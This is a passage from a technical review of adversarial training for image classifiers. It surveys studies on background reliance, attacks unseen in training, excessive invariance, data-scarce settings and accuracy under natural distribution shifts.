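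They then weakened the link between the spurious and core features, and compared an adversarially trained model that used all the features with one that could use only the core features. Before the change, either model could have the lower loss, depending on the settings. The model that used all the features was consistently more vulnerable to the change.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a bird and its background, but less so for colour, which can belong to both. The theory also describes the best possible weights given unlimited data, not the weights that training finds in practice. In this model, standard training puts no weight on spurious features, whereas real image classifiers already use backgrounds. The theory gives a mechanism by which adversarial training could increase that reliance, but experiments are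 needed to test for the effect.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested ten published ResNet-18s and ten published ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with perturbation limits from 0.25 to 5, and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these networks with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 that had standard training.

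ImageNet-9, one of two benchmarks that place objects on new backgrounds, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories. In one of its altered test sets, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same category. In another, the background comes from a random category. Both sets contain composites, so unnatural edges around the object should affect both. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on the match between object and background.

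The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with photographs of places, and the network must distinguish water birds from land birds. The background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these images, to keep the networks adversarially robust. The experiment therefore tests how a classifier uses features that a network has already learned from ImageNet.

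The other two benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, add noise to either the object or the background in ordinary photographs. If noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object, the network probably depends more on the background. RIVAL10 has ten categories and outlines of the objects. Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories but marks core regions less sharply. Both tests adjust for the network's general tolerance of noise, which matters because adversarial training increases that tolerance.

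| Benchmark | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap than standard in 9 of 10 | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap than standard in 10 of 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Relative sensitivity to the object fell as the budget rose | Also fell |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative sensitivity to core regions fell as the budget rose | Did not fall in the same way |

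The results for ℓ2 training are consistent, and the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. The ten networks share their training data and have only two architectures, so they are not independent tests, but the agreement across four benchmarks makes chance an unlikely explanation. Five other architectures, each tested with an ℓ2 budget of 3, gave similar results.

The two background tests provide little evidence that ℓ∞ training has a general effect. Gaps were larger than the standard network's in five or six cases out of ten, which is about what one would expect if the training made no difference. Moayeri and colleagues suggested that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on backgrounds in RIVAL10 but not in Salient ImageNet-1M because spurious features have a smaller scale in the second dataset. With 1,000 categories, an attacker may need only a small change to make a background indicate the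 wrong category. This explanation fits their theory, but they did not measure the scale of the features.

Lower clean accuracy complicates the comparison. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 75.8%, and the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 reached 56.1%. A less accurate network has fewer correct answers to lose, so its background gap in percentage points can understate its reliance on backgrounds. When the backgrounds became random, the adversarially trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy on matching backgrounds, and the standard one lost 9.7%. At the smallest ℓ2 budget, clean accuracy was still 74.1%, so a developer who needs only slight protection loses much less clean accuracy.

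Some ℓ∞ results suggest that adversarial training can instead reduce reliance on backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider version of ResNet-50, the largest ℓ2 budget increased the background gap by half, but some adversarially trained networks had a smaller gap than the standard one. They thought lower clean accuracy might contribute to the smaller gaps, but acknowledged that ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features in some cases and that their theory did not explain why. In their linear model, standard training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training has no reliance to reduce.

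### Ordinary photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the effect also appears in unedited photographs. They used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet but shows the objects in less typical places and positions. The researchers divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, and this ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. The corresponding ratio for ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, was roughly constant.

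They concluded that adversarial training does extra harm only when a change in the data breaks spurious correlations. Noise and blur affect the object and the background alike, so the background still matches the label. The comparison weakens this conclusion because ObjectNet changes object rotation and camera angle as well as the background, and adversarial training might make networks more sensitive to any of these. The ImageNet-C results also cover only noise, blur and digital corruptions. They leave out the weather group, which includes fog, where adversarial training had done the most damage on CIFAR-10-C.

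The ratio also adjusts imperfectly for clean accuracy. If every network scored 30 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would keep 61% of it, and a network with 56% would keep only 46%. Adversarially trained networks would then have lower ratios simply because they are less accurate on ImageNet. The tests with swapped backgrounds are better evidence of what the networks rely on.

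### When a spurious feature improves adversarial robustness

If adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, such features should sometimes help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding a colour to CIFAR-10 images, raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assigned red to the first five categories and green to the other five, then varied how many images received their group's colour, giving the rest the opposite one. The share with the matching colour ranged from 95% down to 50%, where colour gave no information about an image's group.

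They gave ResNet-18 networks standard training on these images, then attacked them on test images in which the colours followed the same pattern. A stronger link between colour and category raised accuracy without an attack, but raised accuracy under attack even more, by up to four times as much.

The size of the colour change explains this. To make a red-shifted image look green-shifted, an attacker has to change two colour channels by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The colour only narrows ten possible categories to five, but a small attack can't erase that information.

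Moayeri and colleagues called the colour experiment contrived, but found the same effect when they changed the lighting instead. They also fine-tuned and tested networks on ImageNet-9 images, using either matching backgrounds throughout or random ones throughout. Every network was more accurate with matching backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar result for frequency shortcuts, simple frequency patterns that let a network recognise a category. Of the four models it compared under attack, the one that relied most on these shortcuts was the most robust. With only four models, differences in their design could also explain the ranking.

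These results limit the claim that reliance on spurious features causes adversarial vulnerability. Faint patterns make a network vulnerable because an attacker can reverse them, but relying on a large coloured area can make a network harder to attack. The results also expose a weakness in the usual tests of adversarial robustness, which normally use images from the same source as the training images. The background still matches the label in these images, so part of a network's robustness score can come from relying on the background. A developer who picks the network with the highest score could therefore pick one that will fail in a new place.

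### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

Wang, Pan and Wang (*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, 2026) found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. They considered two categories, labelled +1 and −1, and two features. The core feature always points towards the correct label on average, but random variation makes it imperfect. The spurious feature points towards the correct label in a share ζ of the training examples and towards the wrong label in the rest. The bias is severe when ζ is 0.95 and absent when ζ is 0.5.

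They measured how easily a classifier can tell the categories apart using each feature. This separability is

m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ,

where μ is the feature's average position for one category and Σ describes its random variation. For a single number with a variance of 1, m is simply μ². A feature with a mean of 2 therefore has four times the separability of one with a mean of 1.

Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights change. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler procedure:

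1. Train a linear classifier on unaltered data.
2. Alter each training example, within the budget, in the direction that most harms this classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the altered data.
4. Compare both classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

Adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations could lower accuracy on the balanced test data when the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to use than the core feature. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate, and also under severe bias if the core feature was easier to use. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

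A rough calculation that ignores random variation suggests why the amount of bias matters. Suppose the core feature has a mean of 1.5, and the spurious feature has a mean of 2 but points to the wrong label in a quarter of the examples. The spurious feature's average support for the correct label is then 0.75 · 2 − 0.25 · 2 = 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduces this support by 10%, to 0.9, and the core feature's support by 7%, to 1.4. The second classifier would therefore tend to shift its weight towards the core feature. If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time, its average support is 1.8, and the same attack removes less than 6% of it. The core feature now loses the larger share, so the weight would tend to shift towards the spurious feature.

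In both theories, ℓ∞ training favours features that are large compared with the budget. But the newer one starts with an imperfect core feature, so standard training already gives the spurious feature some weight, and ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce that weight. This could explain why Moayeri and colleagues found smaller background gaps in some networks, although nobody has shown that those networks met the necessary conditions.

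The evidence for the newer theory comes only from linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues got matching results when they recomputed the attacks at every training step, as in ordinary adversarial training. But they mainly analysed a very small attack budget, 0.01 for features with means between 0.5 and 3, and noted that separability is hard to measure in real images. A developer can't yet use the theory to predict whether ℓ∞ training will help or hurt on a particular set of photographs.

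### Later tests on larger sets of networks

Two later projects compared many ImageNet networks on photographs with and without spurious cues. Adversarially trained networks did poorly in both, though neither project focused mainly on adversarial training.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), by a group that overlaps with the first, ranks the photographs in each category by how strongly they show cues such as water or branches. The researchers measured the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test photographs in each of 357 categories. Every network was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs.

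To adjust for general accuracy, they fitted a straight line that predicts a network's accuracy without the cues from its accuracy with them. This is a better adjustment than the ratio used for ObjectNet because the line need not pass through zero. Adversarially trained ResNets fell further below the line than any other group of networks. However, the variance of the gaps was about three times as large between categories as between networks. The spurious cues in a category's training photographs therefore seem to matter more than whether a network was adversarially trained.

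For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a separate group collected 75 new photographs for each of 100 categories. Each shows a spurious feature without the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. For hummingbirds, the researchers measured how often a network gives a higher hummingbird probability to a photograph of the bird than to one of a feeder alone. A network that always did this would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5.

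| Network | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, first version | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, second version | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |

The first adversarially trained network ranked the photograph without the object higher in 37% of comparisons, compared with 15% for the standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training may account for only part of this difference, because the networks also differ in clean accuracy and other training details. The two standard networks differ by about 0.10, although both have high clean accuracy.

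The same comparison includes three EfficientNets, networks of another design, whose training used adversarial images without sacrificing clean accuracy. They scored 0.826 to 0.831, almost the same as the 0.829 to 0.834 scored by EfficientNets of the same sizes without such training. Training on adversarial images therefore doesn't always increase reliance on spurious features. However, Luo (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, reports that inverse adversarial training, a variant that also uses images altered to make the network more confident, makes networks rely on backgrounds substantially more than ordinary adversarial training does.

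Both large comparisons may be biased because the researchers used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to find the spurious features, and then used its responses to rank or select photographs. They may have found mostly cues that such networks use, and missed others that matter more to standard networks. In response to this concern, *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that networks of very different designs tend to struggle in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69. This shows that standard networks use the cues too, but it doesn't rule out a bias in how much each kind of network appears to use them. The tests on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds avoid this problem because their backgrounds were not selected using an adversarially trained network.

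Developers can reduce this reliance without repeating the adversarial training. *Spuriosity Rankings* retrained only the final layer of five networks, one of them adversarially trained, on the 100 training photographs in each category that showed the spurious cues least. This brought the average gap below 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points. *Spurious Features Everywhere* used a method that needs no retraining and subtracts the support that known spurious features give to a category. It raised the first adversarially trained network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. If the network was using those features to resist attacks, as in the colour experiment, removing them could also lower its adversarial robustness.

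## Attacks that the training did not include

Developers choose the norm and the perturbation budget for adversarial training, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within either. Online advertisers, for example, have changed pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Defense against such attackers depends on how well training on some alterations protects against others.

### What a limit in one norm covers

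For any alteration δ of an image made up of d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, from 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. A network that withstands every alteration with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 4/255 also withstands every alteration with an ℓ1 norm of up to 4/255. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger ℓ1 norms, because an attacker could put the whole alteration into one number and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) allowed ℓ1 alterations of up to 2,000/255, which is 500 times as large. Conversely, a network that withstands all of those ℓ1 alterations is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ alterations only up to about 0.65/255, because changing all 3,072 numbers by that much reaches the ℓ1 limit.

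A network may still resist attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover, but Tramèr and Boneh showed that sometimes no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They used a data model from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can reverse the strong feature, but could shift each weak feature by only 0.0002 if the changes were spread across all of them.

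Combining the features differently doesn't avoid this. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input labelled +1, its weak features point to −1 and its strong feature usually points to +1. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the result looks the same. Any answer a classifier gives to such inputs is right for one group and wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

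They acknowledged that real photographs are much more complicated than this model. They suspected that current networks are vulnerable because the networks learn superficial statistics that behave in some ways like the model's features.

### Networks tested against a second kind of attack

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack and tested them against two. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever attack works on each image.

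| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack (4/255) | ℓ1 attack (2,000/255) | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks gave some protection against the other type, but ℓ1 training gave more. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Accuracy under these changes was about 9%, compared with 5.9% after standard training.

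On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ℓ∞ training gave no protection against ℓ1 attacks. The trained network was 91.1% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but only 12.1% under ℓ1 attacks, about the same as an undefended network (12.4%).

A developer could easily have missed this kind of weakness. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked the same network within an ℓ2 limit using projected gradient descent, it seemed to keep 78.1% accuracy, but an attack that does not use gradients cut this to 14.0%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget used in training. Most pixels in these images are black, and below the threshold the gradient does not show that brightening one further would change the answer. Researchers call this gradient masking. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues also treated pixels as black or white, which made it fragile under random noise.

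### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Hendrycks, who co-wrote the original objection, helped build a benchmark for attacks that a defender has not anticipated. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 networks, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet for their main results. They scored the networks on six attacks outside the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, fog, snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor. The fog and snow differ from common corruptions because a program adjusts them to cause as many errors as possible.

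Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers scaled the scores:

score = 100 · (Σ accuracy of the network) / (Σ best accuracy from training against that attack),

where both sums run over six strengths of the attack. A network that averages 30% accuracy where specially trained networks average 60% scores 50. The table shows what happened as they increased the ℓ∞ training budget.

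| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the training budget rose to 4/255, the network became better at resisting both ℓ∞ attacks and unforeseen attacks. From 8/255 to 16/255, it became better at resisting ℓ∞ attacks but worse at resisting the others. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had begun to fit ℓ∞ alterations while losing protection against other attacks. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen 16/255 and ended up with a network that was weaker against the other attacks. Even at that budget, though, the network scored more than twice as high as the standard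 network on unforeseen attacks.

Training against ℓ2 attacks did better, reaching 50.7 with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. It substantially improved the scores on every attack except fog. Adversarial training had also done badly in fog without an attacker.

The expanded 2023 version of the same paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), used all of ImageNet and reported plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks, including wood-grain rings, coloured polygons and uneven pixelation. It also included a study with people to check that the objects stayed recognisable. A ResNet-50 with standard training averaged only 1.6% accuracy under these attacks. ℓ∞ training with a budget of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and ℓ2 training with a budget of 5 raised it to 13.9%. Both methods improved accuracy under all eight attacks, though sometimes by less than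 a percentage point. On unaltered photographs, they lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5% and 56.1% respectively.

Adversarial training did not make this network more vulnerable to any of the unforeseen attacks, which counts against a sweeping version of the objection. But the trained network still misclassified more than five images in six.

Some networks that had no adversarial training did better. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer convolutional network, averaged 19.2% under the eight attacks and had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, although ℓ∞ attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabeled images, averaged 27.7%. A vision transformer with ℓ∞ training averaged 25.8%, but its clean accuracy was about nine points lower than DINOv2's. These results show that accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks does not reliably predict accuracy under other attacks, but they leave open what adversarial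 training would add to the best of these networks, which differ in size, design and training data.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A network can also learn to ignore small changes that alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. People see a 5, but a network that has learned to ignore changes of this size still classifies the image as a 3. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, a co-author, and other colleagues had described this problem in 2019 without limiting the size of the change.

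If O(x) is the label that people give to an image x, the altered image x* satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x), with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, because the network changes its answer and people don't.

The problem arises because norms do not track meaning. Let x be a picture of a 3, and let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest alteration that makes people see a different digit. Moving the 3 sideways by a pixel can change more pixels than turning it into a 5. If the developer sets the budget below ε*(x), the network can still misread the shifted 3. If the budget is above ε*(x), the training includes the 5 among the altered images and labels it "3", so no budget avoids both errors.

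The mismatch also exists in photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch still visible.

To measure the effect, they altered 100 randomly chosen MNIST digits under each of two norms, ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels) and ℓ∞. They made most of the alterations with a program and some by hand, then had several people label the results. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

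| Alteration | Images that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then gave the images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ alterations of up to 0.4. This means that, for 87% of test images, a proof guarantees that no alteration within the limit will move the network from the correct label. On images altered by a program within that limit, the network agreed with people 60% of the time. On those altered by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, no better than chance. The proof was sound and the network kept its original answers, but those answers were now wrong because the alterations had changed how people labelled the images.

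More robust networks disagreed with people more often. Even networks trained to resist alterations with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

So far, this has been shown mainly on handwritten digits. A budget of 0.4 is very large, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. The usual budget for photographs is about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which networks could resist such large changes, and they expected the problem to appear in photographs once networks became robust enough.

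They traced excessive invariance to what they called overly robust features, which survive the alterations and predict the labels in a dataset but not in the wider task that the dataset represents. These features are superficial statistics, and nothing in adversarial training discourages a model from relying on them. They suggested data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and argued that it might reduce both kinds of error.

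### Attacks aimed at the object when images are scarce

Adversarial training can make a model less robust even to the attack it was trained on. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies directed attacks, in which the attacker uses the perturbation budget to remove information about the object but leaves it recognisable. An attacker might darken a bird without touching the background, or blur it as if it were flying past the camera.

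One study trained ResNet-50 networks on a version of Waterbirds with randomly chosen backgrounds. With fewer than 200 training images, adversarial training against lighting changes made the networks less accurate under lighting changes than standard training did. With more images, it made them more accurate. Under motion blur, adversarial training lowered accuracy with 20 images and raised it with 50. The study found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could cover a two-by-two-pixel square.

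To see where the errors came from, they used the inequality

error under attack ≤ error without attack + susceptibility,

where susceptibility is the share of images on which the attack changes the network's answer. On small sets of bird photographs, adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly but raised the error without an attack by more.

A linear model explains why. One feature, the signal, is r/2 for one category and −r/2 for the other. The remaining d − 1 features are random noise with variance 1. The attacker can shift only the signal, by up to ε. If there are fewer training examples n than noise features, some combination of the noise will separate the training examples by pure chance. Training finds the classifier with the widest margin between the categories, and for this classifier

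(weight on the signal) / (weight on the noise) = (r/2 − ε) / γ,

where γ is the margin that the noise alone provides, roughly √((d − 1)/n). Standard training corresponds to ε = 0. The attack makes the signal look weaker during training, and the chance patterns look as strong as ever, so the classifier moves its weight to them.

With 1,000 features, 50 examples and r = 12, γ is about 4.5. The ratio is then 6/4.5, or 1.3, after standard training and 1.5/4.5, or 0.3, after adversarial training with ε = 4.5. If an attacker shifts the signal by 4.5 once the model is in use, Clarysse and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of about 2% after standard training and 31% after adversarial training.

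Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument depends on the model giving more weight to superficial statistics, and here that happens under conditions that can be stated exactly. The statistics are chance patterns that predict the labels only in the training data. As n grows, γ shrinks and the model gains less from using these patterns, which is consistent with the recovery in the experiments.

Searching more thoroughly for the worst alteration during training also increased the harm on CIFAR-10, because the resulting alterations hid the object more effectively. Stopping training early, a common remedy for overfitting, did not remove the harm. But the experiments that showed harm used far fewer images than most image classifiers train on, and the bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The result therefore applies mainly to developers who adapt a model to a task with very little data.

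### Training against a broader set of alterations

An obvious response to these results is to train against more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried this by attacking each training image in several ways and training on the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose between them, compared with 53.1% for the better of the two networks trained against only one. Against each attack alone, it was four to five percentage points less accurate than the network trained for that attack. On MNIST, a network trained against attacks in three norms was only 52.4% accurate when the attacker could choose among them, although networks trained against a single norm had reached at least 71.8% against that norm.

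The computation needed to generate the attacks for training grows in proportion to their number, and an attacker can still combine them. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained against both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker mixed a weaker version of each.

Training with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together also did little against unforeseen attacks. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, it took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone and raised the average score from 50.7 to 50.9.

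Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger gain on CIFAR-10 from a method that learns which noise to add to resist attacks in several norms at once. They reported that accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 21.4% for the best single-norm network to 51.1%. But single-norm networks of the same design score 41.5% and 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, so the gain may be closer to five points.

Perceptual adversarial training, introduced by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, replaces the ordinary norm with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate comes from the internal responses of an image classifier. On 100 ImageNet categories, the method reached 26.2% accuracy under unforeseen attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best result with an ordinary norm. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised accuracy to 29.5%.

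These gains are modest, and a proof by Tramèr and colleagues gives reason to expect limits. They showed that building a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone with such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labeled image. A distance computed by an imperfect classifier will therefore have errors, which an attacker may be able to use.

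Using more varied training data has worked at least as well as training against a wider range of attacks. PixMix, which blends training images with other complex pictures, gave only 15.0% accuracy under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 by itself. Adding it to ℓ∞ training at a budget of 4/255 raised that accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. AugMix, without any adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's score on the benchmark by Kang and colleagues from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy, though ℓ2 training had reached 50.7.

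Kaufmann and colleagues also trained networks on an artificially generated image set a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 41.5% to 51.5% with ℓ∞ training, and clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 92.4%. But they had halved the perturbation budget, from 8/255 to 4/255, which probably explains part of the gain in clean accuracy.

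## Accuracy on new photographs and other natural shifts

An adversarially trained network can also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Photographs taken in falling snow are a natural shift, but adding snow to existing photographs with software is synthetic, as are other common corruptions, restyled images and adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to find out whether networks that handle synthetic shifts also handle natural ones.

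### Comparing networks that differ in clean accuracy

Image classifiers are usually less accurate on a new set of photographs than on test photographs from their own dataset. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on the new set, so a classifier can look robust merely because it is accurate in general. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which makes a direct comparison with standard training hard to interpret.

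Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 standard networks, plotted their accuracy on new photographs against their clean accuracy, and fitted a line. This line, β, gives the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a network with a given clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs. They fitted the line after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale.

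A training method can raise ρ and still make a network worse on both sets of photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each altered network f′ with the network f it came from, and called the difference relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose standard networks with 76% clean accuracy typically score 64% on new photographs, and those with 60% typically score 47%. Adversarial training lowers one network's clean accuracy from 76% to 60%, and the network scores 50% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness (ρ) is +3 points, because standard networks with the same clean accuracy typically score 47%. Its relative robustness (τ) is −14 points, because standard training would have given 64%. A developer choosing between the two networks needs τ, but ρ is the better measure of whether adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to a shift.

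*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead uses the ratio of accuracy on shifted data to ordinary accuracy, as Moayeri and colleagues did for ObjectNet, and its ratio has the same weakness. The line is also limited, because it is useful only where the two accuracies rise together, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports exceptions.

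### Where adversarially trained networks fall

The line accounted for almost all the variation among standard networks (r² = 1.00) on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original. People are about equally accurate on both sets, but every standard network did worse on the new one. The fit was also close on ObjectNet's household photographs (0.95) and on single frames from one video collection (0.95), but it was looser on frames from another (0.83).

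Adversarial training and other robustness methods gave little or no consistent improvement over the line on these photographs. Taori and colleagues also checked whether effective robustness to synthetic shifts predicts effective robustness to natural ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none.

| New photographs | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks |
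|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Resistance to attacks is therefore almost no help in predicting how well a network will do on ImageNetV2. The figure for ObjectNet is only weakly negative, but its direction matches the lower ratios that Moayeri and colleagues found on that dataset.

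Adversarial training did better on a test that resembles an attack. Taori and colleagues took a video frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, so the test measures how well a network withstands small natural changes in the worst case. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. Yet for ResNet-50 networks the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, because their lower starting accuracy outweighed the smaller drop in accuracy between the single frame and the worst neighbour.

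The clearest benefit was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. One adversarially trained network, with added layers that remove noise from its internal signals, was 22.7 points above the line. It was 5.7 points more accurate than the network it came from, so here the gain more than made up for the lost clean accuracy. A painting changes an object's texture but usually keeps its outline, and Zhang and Zhu had found that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture. AdvProp was 7.5 points above the line and reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any network trained without extra data.

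Researchers can learn little about adversarial training from ImageNet-A, another natural test set. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Most adversarially trained networks fall in the lower group, whatever features they use.

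Like ObjectNet, the other test sets change several things at once, so an error on them can't be traced to a particular feature. A model's position on the line doesn't show which features it uses either. Adversarial training might remove some superficial statistics and give more weight to others that fail equally often on the new photographs, which would leave ρ near zero. In that case, Gilmer and Hendrycks could be right that the features change but wrong about how the change affects accuracy.

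### What the RobustBench analysis adds

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of adversarially trained networks. Its maintainers score each network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, and accept outside attacks that lower the score further. Independent testing matters because developers often overestimate their own defences. For one network, the reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating one of the four attacks from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%.

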